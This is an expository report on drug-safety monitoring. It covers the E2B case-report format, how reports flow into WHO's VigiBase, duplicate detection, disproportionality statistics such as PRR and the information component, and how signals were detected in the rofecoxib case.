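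EMA's committee adopted R3 in June 2013, according to EMA's *ICH guideline E2B (R3) on electronic transmission of individual case safety reports* (2013), and an EU guide followed in December 2014. The FDA did not start accepting R3 reports on marketed drugs until January 2024.

The FDA has two deadlines for R3. It has required the format since 1 April 2026 for reports from commercial trials of new drugs, and it gave companies until 1 October 2026 to switch for marketed drugs. Both deadlines apply to companies that send reports directly from their own databases. A company that can't do this may type its cases into a web form instead. Ana's company, reporting on 19 October, could no longer send the FDA an R2 message.

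The requirement for marketed drugs therefore came more than 13 years after ICH published the guide and 21 years after the first draft. The delay probably did limited harm, because R2 already worked and many regulators accepted it. A similar delay would do more harm in a field with no earlier format to fall back on.

The harmonised format isn't completely uniform either. ICH asked regulators to avoid adding local fields where possible, but the EU guide adds fields, code lists and rules, according to EMA's *Implementing ISO ICSR/ICH E2B(R3)*. The FDA also has a regional guide, so Ana's company has to prepare two slightly different versions of the same case. To limit the differences, ICH now publishes a common template to which each region can add its own fields.

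ICH can make small changes to the format much faster than it can issue a new version. The revised reporting guideline, E2D(R1), called for three new values in C.5.4, the field for the type of study or programme that a case came from. One is for patient support programmes, such as one in which a nurse phones hundreds of patients. EMA explained that ICH would first issue the values in a short information paper and update the full package later. The FDA already accepts them. ICH can add values this way because it keeps its code lists separate from the structure of the message.

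VigiBase still stores reports according to R2, Barrett and colleagues wrote in October 2026. ICH supplies a tool that converts messages between the versions, but R2 has no place for some of what R3 records. If an R3 report describes a mild rash and a liver injury that put the patient in hospital, the R2 version can show that the case involved a hospital stay, but its seriousness fields can't show which reaction caused it. An analyst in Uppsala would have to look for that in the narrative, if the national centre had sent one.

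## What operating records show about the flow of reports into VigiBase

Companies have legal deadlines for sending case reports to a regulator. In most countries, though, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre can only ask the national centre to forward those reports to VigiBase by a certain time, and the national centre's staff decide whether to do so.

### How national centres send reports

To take part in the WHO programme, a country's health ministry or another national authority sets up a centre. Uppsala Monitoring Centre asks these centres to send reports every quarter, use a format compatible with E2B, and pay attention to quality and completeness. Its list of obligations includes no penalty for sending reports late or not at all. The programme relies on what members get in return, such as training, early notice of possible safety problems, and software. The software includes VigiFlow, which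 lets a centre collect and store its reports, and VigiLyze, which lets it search and analyse reports from every member.

Nearly every country has joined WHO's drug monitoring programme. Its members cover about 99% of the world's population, according to UMC's *The WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring*, but that figure doesn't measure how many of those people's side effects are reported to VigiBase.

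UMC's *Sending reports to VigiLyze* explains that staff using VigiFlow can open a report and press "Send copy", or select several reports from a list and send them together. The button doesn't work if a compulsory field is empty. The software masks some details about the patient and the reporter in the copy. VigiLyze takes in new reports on Sundays and Wednesdays, so the longest wait at this stage is about four days.

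Someone at the centre still has to send reports to VigiBase manually. If the centre later changes a report, an exclamation mark appears beside it in the list until someone sends the new version. An understaffed centre could therefore have hundreds of good reports, and corrections to old ones, that nobody in Uppsala can see.

Centres that use other software must be able to export their reports in the right format. Brazil joined the programme in 2001, but its national system wasn't compatible with E2B, so staff had to type reports into VigiFlow by hand.

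The European Union is the main exception, because EMA sends reports to Uppsala on behalf of the member states. It has done so since 2017, according to EMA's *Transfer of data on suspected adverse reactions to WHO*. EU law requires EMA to make reports of reactions in the EU "promptly available" to WHO, but doesn't define "promptly" as a number of days.

EMA forwarded 1,010,544 reports to WHO in 2018 (*2018 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*), 759,260 in 2023 (*2023 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*), 653,961 in 2024 (*2024 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*) and 658,743 in 2025. The end of the Covid-19 vaccination campaigns explains much of the recent decline in European reporting, but it can't explain why the 2025 total was a third lower than in 2018, before the vaccines existed. A lower total could mean fewer side effects, less diligent reporting or fewer follow-ups, and the totals alone can't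 show which.

These figures also exceed the number of patients, because each follow-up counts as another report. In 2025 EudraVigilance received 641,898 reports on marketed medicines from the European Economic Area, describing 463,567 cases. At the same ratio, the reports that EMA forwarded to WHO would describe about 476,000 patients.

### What VigiBase contains

Panajotovikj and Mestres give the best recent description of VigiBase's contents. They compared it with three national databases as they stood on 31 December 2025: FAERS, which was the FDA's main database for medicines; VAERS, the American database for vaccines; and JADER, Japan's database for drugs.

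| Database | Reports (millions) | After removing duplicates (millions) | Share of these found in no other database |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | 42.4 | 39.5 | 68.4% |
| FAERS | 26.3 | 20.3 | 44.8% |
| VAERS | 2.7 | 2.3 | 41.5% |
| JADER | 0.9 | 0.9 | 92.4% |

About 11.1 million reports were in both VigiBase and FAERS, which is 28% of VigiBase and more than half of FAERS. An analyst who finds the same pattern in both databases may be looking at the same patients twice, and shouldn't treat the second database as independent confirmation.

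To match reports by their contents, Panajotovikj and Mestres converted drug names to a common dictionary and reactions to MedDRA's Preferred Terms. They then compared nine items: the drugs, each drug's role, the reactions, the reason for treatment, the average time from dose to reaction, the day of the reaction, the patient's age and sex, and the part of the world. They counted two reports as duplicates if all nine items matched, or if the only difference was one missing entry or one wrong character in the reactions, the drugs' roles or the reasons for treatment.

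This method can wrongly match reports about different patients, and it can miss duplicates. It compares only the items that both reports contain, and it treats an item missing from both as a match. If two American women each had a headache after taking ibuprofen, and neither report gave an age or a date, the method would probably count them as one patient. If two senders chose different MedDRA terms for Ana's liver inflammation, it would count her as two patients.

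The result for Japan suggests that the method misses many matches. Japan has belonged to the WHO programme for decades, yet the method found fewer than 8% of the reports in JADER in any of the other databases. This seems more likely to be because the two versions of a Japanese report differ too much to match than because Japan sends few of its reports. If the method does miss matches, some of the 9.1 million reports that seem to exist only in FAERS may also be in VigiBase.

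The total number of reports in VigiBase is uncertain. Barrett and colleagues at Uppsala Monitoring Centre put it at 44 million in January 2026, 1.6 million more than the count for the end of December. VigiBase received about 40% of its reports in the last five years, or roughly 3.4 million a year, so the difference is about half a year's reports. The two groups probably counted in different ways.

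Covid-19 vaccines appear in 13.9% of VigiBase reports. Excluding those reports, 43.7% come from the Americas, 26.7% from Europe and 21.1% from the Western Pacific, which includes China, Japan and Australia. South-East Asia accounts for 4.1%, the Eastern Mediterranean for 2.9% and Africa for 1.6%, although roughly one person in seven lives in WHO's African region. VigiBase is therefore much better able to reveal a rare side effect of a new American cancer drug than one caused by a malaria drug taken mostly by African patients.

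### How late reports arrive

EMA's report for 2025 charts the share of reports that reached EudraVigilance on time. The figures are 96.9% and 80.4% for companies, and 86.0% and 70.7% for national authorities. One figure in each pair is for serious cases, which are due within 15 days, and the other is for non-serious cases, which are due within 90. The charts' labels don't make clear which is which, but the higher figures are probably for serious cases because the figures appear in the same order as the deadlines.

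If that reading is right, about 3 in every 100 serious reports from companies were late, compared with 14 in every 100 from national authorities. Senders may deal with serious cases first and let the others wait. On either reading, the authorities were late more often than the companies they regulate. They have improved since 2024, however, when their two figures were 84.8% and 61.0%, according to EMA. Their lateness also affects fewer reports, since they sent about 14% of the reports on marketed medicines that EudraVigilance received in 2025.

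EMA's figures understate how old the information is, because the count starts only when the sender receives it. EMA explained in 2018 that when another organisation passes a case to a company, the company's 15 days start when it receives the case. If a case passes through three companies before it reaches EudraVigilance and each takes 15 days, all three are on time but the information is 45 days old.

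Nobody appears to have published how long reports take to get from a national centre to VigiBase. The table shows the available data for each stage of reporting.

| Stage | Limit or schedule | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's reaction to first report | None for doctors or patients in the international rules | None known |
| Company to EudraVigilance | 15 or 90 days | 96.9% and 80.4% on time |
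| National authority to EudraVigilance | 15 or 90 days | 86.0% and 70.7% on time |
| EudraVigilance to Uppsala | "Promptly" | None known |
| Other national centres to Uppsala | Quarterly, as a request | None known |
| VigiFlow to the analysis tool | Twice a week | None needed |

A serious case from a non-European centre that sends reports daily could reach VigiLyze within three weeks of day zero. A case from a centre that sends reports quarterly could take more than three months, and one from a centre that has stopped sending reports would never arrive. Without measurements, nobody outside Uppsala can tell how common each of these situations is.

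The missing figure should be easy to produce. Every E2B message contains the date the sender first received the case, so UMC could subtract it from the date the report arrived in VigiBase. A median for each country would show where the delays are, and whether the quarterly request matters in practice or most centres now send reports much more often.

### Reactions that nobody reports

Most side effects never become case reports. The standard reference is a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, which covers 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the number of reactions that doctors or patients had reported with an estimate of how many had occurred, for example from a close review of hospital patients. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

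Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some of the comparisons. In the 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share that went unreported was 85%. At that rate, only about 15 of every 100 patients with such a reaction appeared in the reports.

Six reports in VigiBase of liver failure after a drug are a reason to investigate, but they give very little information about how common the reaction is. If 94% of cases went unreported, the six reports represent about 100 patients. If 82% went unreported, they represent about 33, and if 98% did, about 300. The rate of underreporting also varies with the drug, the reaction and the country.

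Publicity can change how much people report, as the Covid-19 vaccines showed. According to EMA, EudraVigilance received 647,393 reports from patients and other consumers in Europe in 2022 and 176,044 in 2023, of which 67,994 were about the vaccines. By 2025 the total had fallen to 113,300, about a third less than in 2018. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans had learned during the pandemic that they could report a side effect, but there is little sign that they went on to do so for their other medicines.

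News coverage can raise or lower the number of reports as easily as a drug can. This matters for any new reporting system, because its first years are likely to include both heavy publicity and long quiet periods.

### Details that are missing

Reports that are filed often lack basic facts. About a quarter of VigiBase reports have no age and very few include the patient's weight, but national databases have gaps too. Excluding Covid-19 vaccine reports, Panajotovikj and Mestres found the patient's sex in only 53.8% of FAERS reports, compared with 95.7% in Japan's JADER. Physicians submit 70.5% of Japan's reports, whereas consumers submit 53.4% of FAERS reports. That may explain part of the difference, since physicians usually have the patient's records.

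Some details are probably lost before reports reach VigiBase in Uppsala. FAERS reports include the patient's weight 21.6% of the time. If that were also true of the 11.1 million reports that VigiBase shares with FAERS, those reports alone would put a weight in about 6% of all VigiBase reports. The actual figure is 5.8%, even though it also counts weights in reports from the rest of the world. This calculation is rough, and the comparison wasn't designed to test for lost details, but it suggests that VigiBase's copy of a report can contain less information than the original.

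Some of the information is lost deliberately, to protect patients' privacy. VigiFlow masks personal details before it shares a report, and in 2025 EMA published instructions on which details senders must mask or leave out in reports to EudraVigilance. Analysts therefore have fewer facts with which to judge a case or recognize a duplicate.

### The same patient twice

Duplicate reports can make a harmless drug look dangerous. If three organisations each report Ana's case and nobody links the reports, an analyst sees three patients with liver inflammation. Cases from medical journals are especially likely to be duplicated, because many companies read the same articles and each must report what it finds.

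The easiest remedy is to prevent duplicates. Since July 2015, EMA has run a service that searches the medical literature and enters cases on behalf of all the companies that would otherwise each do so separately. EMA says the service created over 58,000 cases in its first ten years.

EMA also looks for duplicates among the reports it already has. In 2025 it assessed 202,820 pairs of suspected duplicates and created 106,666 master reports, each combining the information from a set of duplicates. That was twice as many master reports as in 2024. EMA attributes part of the increase to a more precise algorithm and part to clearing up small groups of duplicates in data from Canada.

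Duplicates are harder to find in VigiBase because its roughly 27 million drug reports from before 2023 can form about 360 trillion pairs, almost none of which are duplicates. For more than a decade, UMC has relied on a program called vigiMatch to find the duplicates. Barrett and colleagues built and tested a successor.

The new program compares two reports only if they share an active substance and at least one reaction in the same organ system. It then adds up points for how well they match. Two reports that both name a rarely reported drug get more points than two that both name paracetamol, because the first match is less likely to be a coincidence. The program subtracts points for differences but not for missing values.

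The old program measured rarity against reports worldwide, while the new one uses reports from the country concerned. The new program also uses every date it can find, including those in the narrative, and gives partial credit for dates a few days apart. It also counts it as evidence of a match if one report cites the other's case number. It classifies a pair as duplicates if the weighted total passes a threshold, but rejects any pair whose ages, sexes and dates on balance count against a match, however well the drugs and reactions agree.

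Barrett and colleagues set the weights with a support vector machine, a machine-learning method that finds the widest gap between two groups of examples. The examples were known duplicates, known non-duplicates and millions of random pairs. They trained one model for drugs and another for vaccines, excluding Covid-19 vaccines because their reports were so numerous and unusual.

The team measured precision, the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates, by feeding each model random pairs until it had flagged 100. The drug model had to go through 20.5 billion pairs to reach that number. A doctor on the team judged 54 of the 100 to be duplicates, compared with 41 for the old program. The figure for the vaccine model was 92. A second team member labelled the same pairs, and the two agreed reasonably well but not closely (a kappa score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement).

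Recall, the share of real duplicates that a program finds, was measured mostly against lists of confirmed duplicates from authorities in the United States, Spain, the Netherlands and Britain. The drug model found 40% to 86% of them, depending on the list, and the old program found 24% to 53%. The vaccine model found 80% to 85%. Some of the misses were unavoidable, because the authorities had recognised the duplicates from details that never reached VigiBase. Patient initials, which the old program used, are no longer in VigiBase.

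The new program is clearly better, but it isn't accurate enough to delete drug reports by itself. Nearly half the pairs it flags are not duplicates, and on some lists it misses more than half of the real duplicates. It is more useful for picking out reports that an analyst should compare.

The old program had the most worrying results. Barrett and colleagues ran both programs on every report from three unnamed countries and looked at 15 of the pairs each program flagged in each country.

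| Country | Reports | Left after the old program | Left after the new program | Real duplicates among 15 flagged pairs (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African country A | 19,042 | 13,363 | 18,756 | 0, 6 |
| African country B | 4,363 | 3,503 | 4,243 | 0, 13 |
| European country | 1,004 | 976 | 987 | 8, 6 |

In the first African country, an analyst who trusted the old program would have set aside 30% of the reports as duplicates, but none of the 15 flagged pairs that were checked was a real duplicate. Because the sample was so small, as many as 20% of the flagged pairs could still have been real duplicates, by the rule of three. Even then, most of the reports set aside would have described different patients.

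The likely cause is that public health programmes often give one medicine to many similar people in the same week, so their reports look alike. A drug that is rare worldwide may also be routine in the country running the programme. The region with the fewest reports in VigiBase therefore also risked losing the largest share of them to false matches. Similarly, a faulty update to an AI model could lead thousands of users to report the same failure on the same day, and a program that looks for duplicates might discard the reports that show how far the failure has spread.

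### American reports after the US left WHO

In March 2026 the FDA changed VigiBase's largest overlapping source by launching a merged database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). According to the FDA, it used to process about 6 million reports a year in seven databases that together cost about $37 million a year to run. That is roughly $6 a report, not counting what companies spend preparing them. The FDA expects AEMS to save about $120 million over five years, which would cut running costs to around $13 million a year.

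The new system started with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the FDA planned to add the other products it regulates, such as medical devices and tobacco, by the end of May. More importantly, AEMS publishes reports in real time, whereas the FDA used to publish them every quarter. Researchers may now see an American report online before a centre that sends quarterly batches would have passed it to Uppsala.

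The United States also left WHO in January 2026, and it is unclear whether the FDA still sends its reports to VigiBase. The exit didn't necessarily stop them, since they go to a Swedish foundation, not WHO's headquarters. But the FDA didn't mention WHO or VigiBase in its announcement of AEMS, and the comparison that found 11.1 million shared reports ends on 31 December 2025, a few weeks before the exit. Measuring the overlap again at the end of 2026 would help show whether American reports are still arriving.

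If they have stopped, the old reports remain useful, but VigiBase would gradually lose coverage of new drugs in one of the world's largest markets. European data would not replace the missing reports. EudraVigilance receives serious American cases from companies that sell the same medicine in Europe, but EMA's duty to share reports with WHO covers only reactions that occurred in the EU. UMC could instead copy reports from the public version of AEMS, but the FDA removes information that could identify patients, so the copies might be harder to assess and check for duplicates.

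## How signals are found in millions of reports, and how well the statistics work

VigiBase receives about 3.4 million reports a year, far more than the staff in Uppsala could read. Volume was already a problem in 1998, when an expert panel had to find new signals in a database that held nearly two million reports and gained about 35,000 every quarter. Bate, Lindquist and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, called that task daunting and proposed that a computer do the first search. The computer looks for disproportionality, meaning that people report a drug and a reaction together more often than expected. Experts then concentrate on those pairs.

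### The two-by-two table

An analyst checks whether a drug has too many reports of a reaction by sorting all the reports in the database into four groups. Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports name the reaction, as do 2,000 of the million reports on other drugs.

| | Names the reaction | Doesn't name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on this drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Reports on other drugs | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |
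| All reports | 2,020 | 998,980 | 1,001,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share of this drug's reports by its share of all the other reports:

PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (2,000 / 1,000,000) = 2% / 0.2% = 10

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 to 15.5, so chance is a poor explanation. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rules for flagging a pair. Analysts generally require at least three reports, plus either a lower confidence limit above 1 or a PRR of at least 2 that also passes a chi-square test. Some analysts require more reports, such as Panajotovikj and Mestres, who required five.

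Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a different measure, the information component (IC), which compares the observed number of reports, O, with the expected number, E. E is the number there would be if the reaction were as common in this drug's reports as in the whole database. Here E is 1,000 × 2,020 / 1,001,000, or about 2.02.

IC = log2((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)) = log2(20.5 / 2.52) ≈ 3.0

Each unit of the IC is a doubling, so an IC of 3 means roughly eight times as many reports as expected. The plain ratio of observed to expected reports can be higher, such as ten, mainly because the IC adds a half to both counts. *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery* (Norén, Hopstadius and Bate, 2011) recommends this kind of adjustment, called shrinkage, because ratios are unstable when the expected count is tiny. If an analyst expects 0.01 reports and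 finds one, the plain ratio is 100, which looks alarming for a single patient. Adding the halves reduces it to about 3.

### Why one or two reports are never enough

Analysts usually ignore a positive IC unless the lower end of its 95% interval is also above zero. A published approximation gives that lower bound:

Lower bound ≈ IC − 3.3(O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

*Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, a search of American reports on cancer drugs, used this version. In the worked example, subtracting the two corrections, 0.73 and 0.02, gives a lower bound of about 2.3, so the drug passes easily.

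With very few reports, the corrections are larger than the highest possible IC. For a given number of reports, O, the IC approaches its upper limit of log2(2O + 1) as the expected count approaches zero. The table applies the approximation to small counts.

| Reports observed | Highest possible lower bound | Lower bound is positive if the expected count is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | Never |
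| 2 | −0.3 | Never |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

So the minimum is three reports, and three are enough only if the expected count for the pair is very low. Oracle's *Information Component computations*, a manual for commercial signal-detection software, explains that the approximation sets the bounds slightly too low for small counts, but the exact calculation also excludes pairs with one or two reports. R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page for a free statistics package, says that the count must exceed three, but by the formula on the same page, exactly three reports are enough if the expected count is below about 0.34.

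Suppose Ana's arthritis tablet has 100 reports in VigiBase, three of them of liver inflammation, and that 0.2% of all reports name liver inflammation. The expected count is 0.2 and the lower bound is about 0.25, so the pair stands out. Now suppose 100 more patients report headaches after taking the tablet. The expected count doubles to 0.4 and the lower bound falls below zero, to about −0.1. The pair no longer stands out, although the three liver cases haven't changed. A fourth report of liver inflammation would make the pair stand out again.

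Requiring a minimum number of reports keeps out a lot of noise. It also means that a doctor reading the first report of a side effect can recognize a convincing case that this kind of statistic can't flag. Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *What is a signal?* says that a signal typically comes from more than one report, which doesn't rule out a signal from a single report.

### From a flagged pair to a signal

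Many flagged pairs are false alarms because there are so many pairs to test. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 8,485 drugs and 24,537 reaction terms in the four databases they compared, which makes about 208 million possible pairs. Most never appear in a report. But if a million unrelated pairs had enough reports to test, and each had a 2.5% chance of passing, the computer would flag about 25,000 of them by chance. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore insist on calling a flagged pair a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and reserve "signal" for something people have examined and found plausible.

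Assessors first check whether a suspected side effect is new by looking for it on the drug's label. This can be difficult because, as Cutroneo and colleagues point out, labels for the same kind of drug can disagree, and a label may use one phrase to cover several MedDRA terms. For example, a search for "subacute kidney injury" could find nothing on a label that covers it under "acute kidney injury".

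Then somebody has to read the reports to check whether the reaction started after the patient took the drug, whether the patient recovered on stopping it, whether another illness could explain the reaction, and whether the patients resemble one another. The answers are often in the narratives, but the public version of the FDA's data omits the narratives to protect patients' privacy. University researchers who download that data can calculate ratios but can't do this review without asking the regulator for the narratives. Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published analyses stop at the ratio and describe it as a risk.

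*vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes Uppsala Monitoring Centre's routine, which starts with a new screen about every six months. Staff spend roughly two weeks working down a ranked list of drug-reaction pairs, discarding those already on the label and those that look unconvincing. A medical doctor must agree before a pair goes forward. Clinical experts, some from outside the organisation, then assess it in depth and decide whether to tell the members about it. For the May 2014 screen, these assessments took up to 15 months. A report that arrived just after one screen could therefore wait six months for the next and then more than a year for a decision. According to Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Communicating signals*, members receive the result through VigiLyze as a suspicion of varying strength that usually needs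 further evaluation.

EMA screens more often. In 2025 it generated 14,555 statistical reports on 2,799 active substances, at intervals of one, three or six months depending on the substance. Judging from these totals, about 640 substances had a report every month and about 830 had one every six months.

EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail that year, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*. Database screening produced 68% of them and the medical literature 27%. Most of the rest came from other authorities, including Uppsala.

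| Result of EMA's review | Potential signals in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Closed | 894 |
| Kept under observation | 99 |
| Review still under way | 175 |
| Taken to the safety committee | 33 |
| Total | 1,201 |

The committee assessed 60 signals, including the 27 that national regulators had validated. By the end of the year, it had recommended changes to the product information for 26 and routine monitoring for 12. The changes included one about eyelash growth in people taking the cancer drug afatinib and one about a new aspect of the antipsychotic clozapine's known risk of causing a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. One signal, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal EU review of the product. The other 21 assessments were unfinished.

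About 3% of the potential signals that EMA's staff review, or about one in 36, reach the committee, a share that EMA describes as fairly stable. The share that leads to a new warning can't be calculated by dividing 26 by 1,201, which would give 2%, because some of the 26 came from national regulators and the 1,201 doesn't include the suspicions those regulators discarded.

The number of potential signals EMA reviews has also fallen every year since 2020, when it was 1,888. The cause could be better filtering or fewer signals to find once the pandemic had passed, but the annual totals don't show which.

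### How much earlier the statistics find a harm

The best-known test of these methods uses EMA's database. In *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in EudraVigilance post-authorization data*, Alvarez, Hidalgo and colleagues (2010) looked at 191 products whose labels had gained 532 side effects between September 2003 and March 2007. They classed 405 of these as medically important. They then checked the database to see when a simple rule would have flagged each one. The rule required at least three reports and a lower confidence limit for the PRR above 1.

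| When the rule flagged the reaction | Important reactions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before regulators had raised it by other means | 217 | 54% |
| After regulators had raised it | 79 | 20% |
| Not during the study | 109 | 27% |

In the 217 successful cases, the rule was ahead by an average of 2.45 years, which could spare many patients harm if the drug is widely used. The rule also flagged 1,561 pairs that somebody would have had to evaluate, or 7.2 for each reaction it found early. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a regulator with a few trained assessors.

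The average gain of 2.45 years, however, leaves out the 188 reactions for which the rule was late or of no use. Counting those as zero lowers the average to about 1.3 years. The study also counted the gain from the date the computer flagged the pair, but an assessor would still have had to pick the pair out from the others and be convinced by it. If that took as long as some of Uppsala's in-depth assessments, much of the gain would be lost. The study included only harms that regulators eventually found, so it can't show how often the rule flags or misses harms that everyone else has missed.

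Alvarez and colleagues examined the 188 failures and found a clear explanation for 111. They concluded that regulators should use the statistics alongside their older methods. That seems right, since the statistics failed to detect the side effect first in nearly half the cases.

Caster, Sandberg and colleagues compared the results of two methods that Uppsala had used in practice. From 2009 to 2013, its staff looked at pairs of new drugs and serious reactions when the IC's lower bound first rose above zero. In 2014 they switched to vigiRank, a score that is also higher when reports are detailed, are recent, include narratives or come from several countries.

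| | Disproportionality alone, 2009–2013 | vigiRank, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs given a first look | 1,592 | 194 |
| Pairs assessed in depth | 215 | 18 |
| Signals | 19 | 6 |
| Signals per 100 first looks | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. With only six signals, vigiRank's true yield could be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. The comparison is also a little unfair to the old method. Staff using vigiRank started with the highest-scoring pairs and stopped after 194, whereas before 2014 they had reviewed every pair that passed the threshold. The people doing the initial reviews had also changed. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, who all worked at Uppsala Monitoring Centre, asked for independent verification.

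Even at the better rate, about 97 of every 100 top-ranked pairs are dismissed or have to wait for more reports. A first look at each pair is quick, so the low yield matters less. A pair with only disproportionality in its favour gets a vigiRank score of 0.023, on a scale that goes up to 0.34, and none of the 194 pairs scored below 0.061. A few well-documented cases from different countries can therefore count for more than a high ratio, so a national centre that removes details from its reports makes signals harder to find.

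### Masking and publicity

Disproportionality depends on the other reports in the database as much as on those about the drug. If another product has very many reports of the same reaction, those reports raise the expected count for other products and can hide a real problem, an effect called masking.

This effect can be strong. Suppose 160,000 reports on a new vaccine are added to the database containing the drug with 20 cases among 1,000 reports, and 16,000 of them name the same reaction. The vaccine then accounts for about 14% of the database, roughly the share that Covid-19 vaccines have in VigiBase. The reaction now appears in 18,000 of the 1,160,000 reports on products other than the drug, so the drug's PRR falls from 10 to 1.3 and the lower bound of its IC falls from 2.3 to about −0.4. An analyst who relied on either measure would pass over the drug, even though it is no safer than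 before.

The simplest remedy is to leave the vaccine out of the comparison, as Panajotovikj and Mestres did with Covid-19 vaccines when they looked for disproportionate pairs. A working group of EMA and the national regulators has also assessed how much those vaccines masked other signals, but EMA's annual report lists the project without giving the result.

Searching part of the database can also help. *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* describes eight signals that Uppsala Monitoring Centre found by screening children's reports separately. Six suggested new side effects, and labels have since changed for three of those. The signals for five drugs, including the epilepsy drug levetiracetam and the allergy drug desloratadine, were also relevant to adults, yet none of the five was disproportionate in VigiBase as a whole. An analyst could also split the database by country,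 sex or disease, but each split adds more pairs to test and so more flags raised by chance.

Publicity distorts the figures in the other direction. Suppose a newspaper story links the reaction to the drug with 20 cases, and 100 patients report it who otherwise would not have. The drug now has 120 cases among 1,100 reports, and its PRR rises from 10 to about 55, although no one else has fallen ill. Even if the new reports are all honest and describe real illnesses, they don't independently support the suspicion, because it prompted them. An assessor can allow for this by giving more weight to reports dated before the story appeared.

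### Nobody counts the users

The most basic limit on all these methods is that a database of case reports has no record of the patients who took a drug and were fine, so it can't show what fraction of users the drug harms.

The PRR doesn't solve this, and it can even rank two drugs in the wrong order. Suppose drug A and drug B each have a million users. Drug A has 1,000 reports, including 20 of liver inflammation, and drug B has 10,000, including 100 of liver inflammation. If liver inflammation makes up 0.2% of the reports for other drugs, drug A has a PRR of 10 and drug B has a PRR of 5. But drug B has five times as many reports of liver inflammation for the same number of users. Its PRR is lower only because it also has many more reports of other reactions.

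Caster, Norén and Edwards (2014), in *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports*, showed how to use case reports to set lower and upper limits on the risk of a reaction. The lower limit is the number of reports of the reaction divided by the number of courses of treatment, which has to come from outside the database. The true risk should be higher, since most cases go unreported. The upper limit is the reaction's share of all the drug's reports, so it needs no outside data. It holds if a course of treatment leads on average to no more than one bout of side effects, and if people report this reaction at least as readily as the drug's other side effects.

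In the paper's invented example, 4,900 of a million treatments with a painkiller lead to bleeding in the gut, a risk of 0.49%. The database has 16,000 reports on the painkiller, of which 400 mention the bleeding. The lower limit for the risk is 400 reports per million treatments, or 0.04%, and the upper limit is 400 out of 16,000 reports, or 2.5%. The true risk lies between these limits, but the lower limit is about a twelfth of the true risk and the upper limit is about five times the true risk.

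They also tried the method on Pandemrix, a 2009 flu pandemic vaccine suspected of causing narcolepsy, a rare sleep disorder, in children and teenagers. To limit the effect of publicity, they used only reports from before mid-August 2010. Finland had vaccinated 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 and had 177 reports on that group, one of which mentioned narcolepsy. The limits were therefore about 1.5 and 5,650 cases per million. An epidemiological study later counted 46 cases among those vaccinated, or 67 per million. That figure fell within the limits, but a range that wide would be little help to a health minister deciding whether to stop a vaccination campaign.

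Finland had one report of narcolepsy at that point, and Sweden had six. One report is below the minimum for a statistical signal, so a computer searching only Finland's reports could not have flagged narcolepsy.

Health records have so far contributed little to finding new harms, even though, unlike side-effect reports, they include patients who took a drug without trouble. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real-World Evidence to Inform Decision-Making* describes a pilot that searched British family doctors' records and produced about 500 statistical signals. Reviewers closed more than 400 of them at the validation stage. Three FDA studies that searched insurance and medical records for unexpected harms from particular drugs found no new signals. Of more than 2,400 drug-safety signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% came from epidemiological data, and in most of those cases researchers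 were using the data to check a suspicion from another source, such as a clinical trial or a case report.

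## How long detection and action took in four drug-safety crises

Studies of signal statistics mostly don't cover what happens after a statistical flag, but a flag protects nobody until somebody acts on it. Dated records of past crises show how long the other steps can take. The four crises described here differed widely in speed. They involved the painkiller rofecoxib, two Covid-19 vaccines, the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq, and cough syrups contaminated with an industrial solvent.

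### Rofecoxib, 1999–2004

Merck began selling rofecoxib in the United States as Vioxx in May 1999. The drug caused less stomach bleeding than older painkillers, but it also caused heart attacks. Nobody can date the first heart attack it caused, because such a heart attack looks like any other, and many people with arthritis are old enough to have one anyway.

Merck saw the first strong evidence of rofecoxib's heart risk in March 2000, in its own trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The paper left out three more heart attacks in the rofecoxib group, which would have brought the totals to 20 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen.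 In December 2005 the journal's editors revealed that at least two of the authors had known about the three for more than four months before publication. The authors replied that these heart attacks came after the trial's cut-off date for such events.

Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen preventing them rather than rofecoxib causing them. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to explain the whole difference, and aspirin prevents only about a quarter to a third.

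The FDA's advisers discussed the trial in February 2001, and the label changed in April 2002, two years after Merck saw the results. The FDA had to negotiate the wording with Merck, because Congress didn't give it the power to order new safety warnings until 2007.

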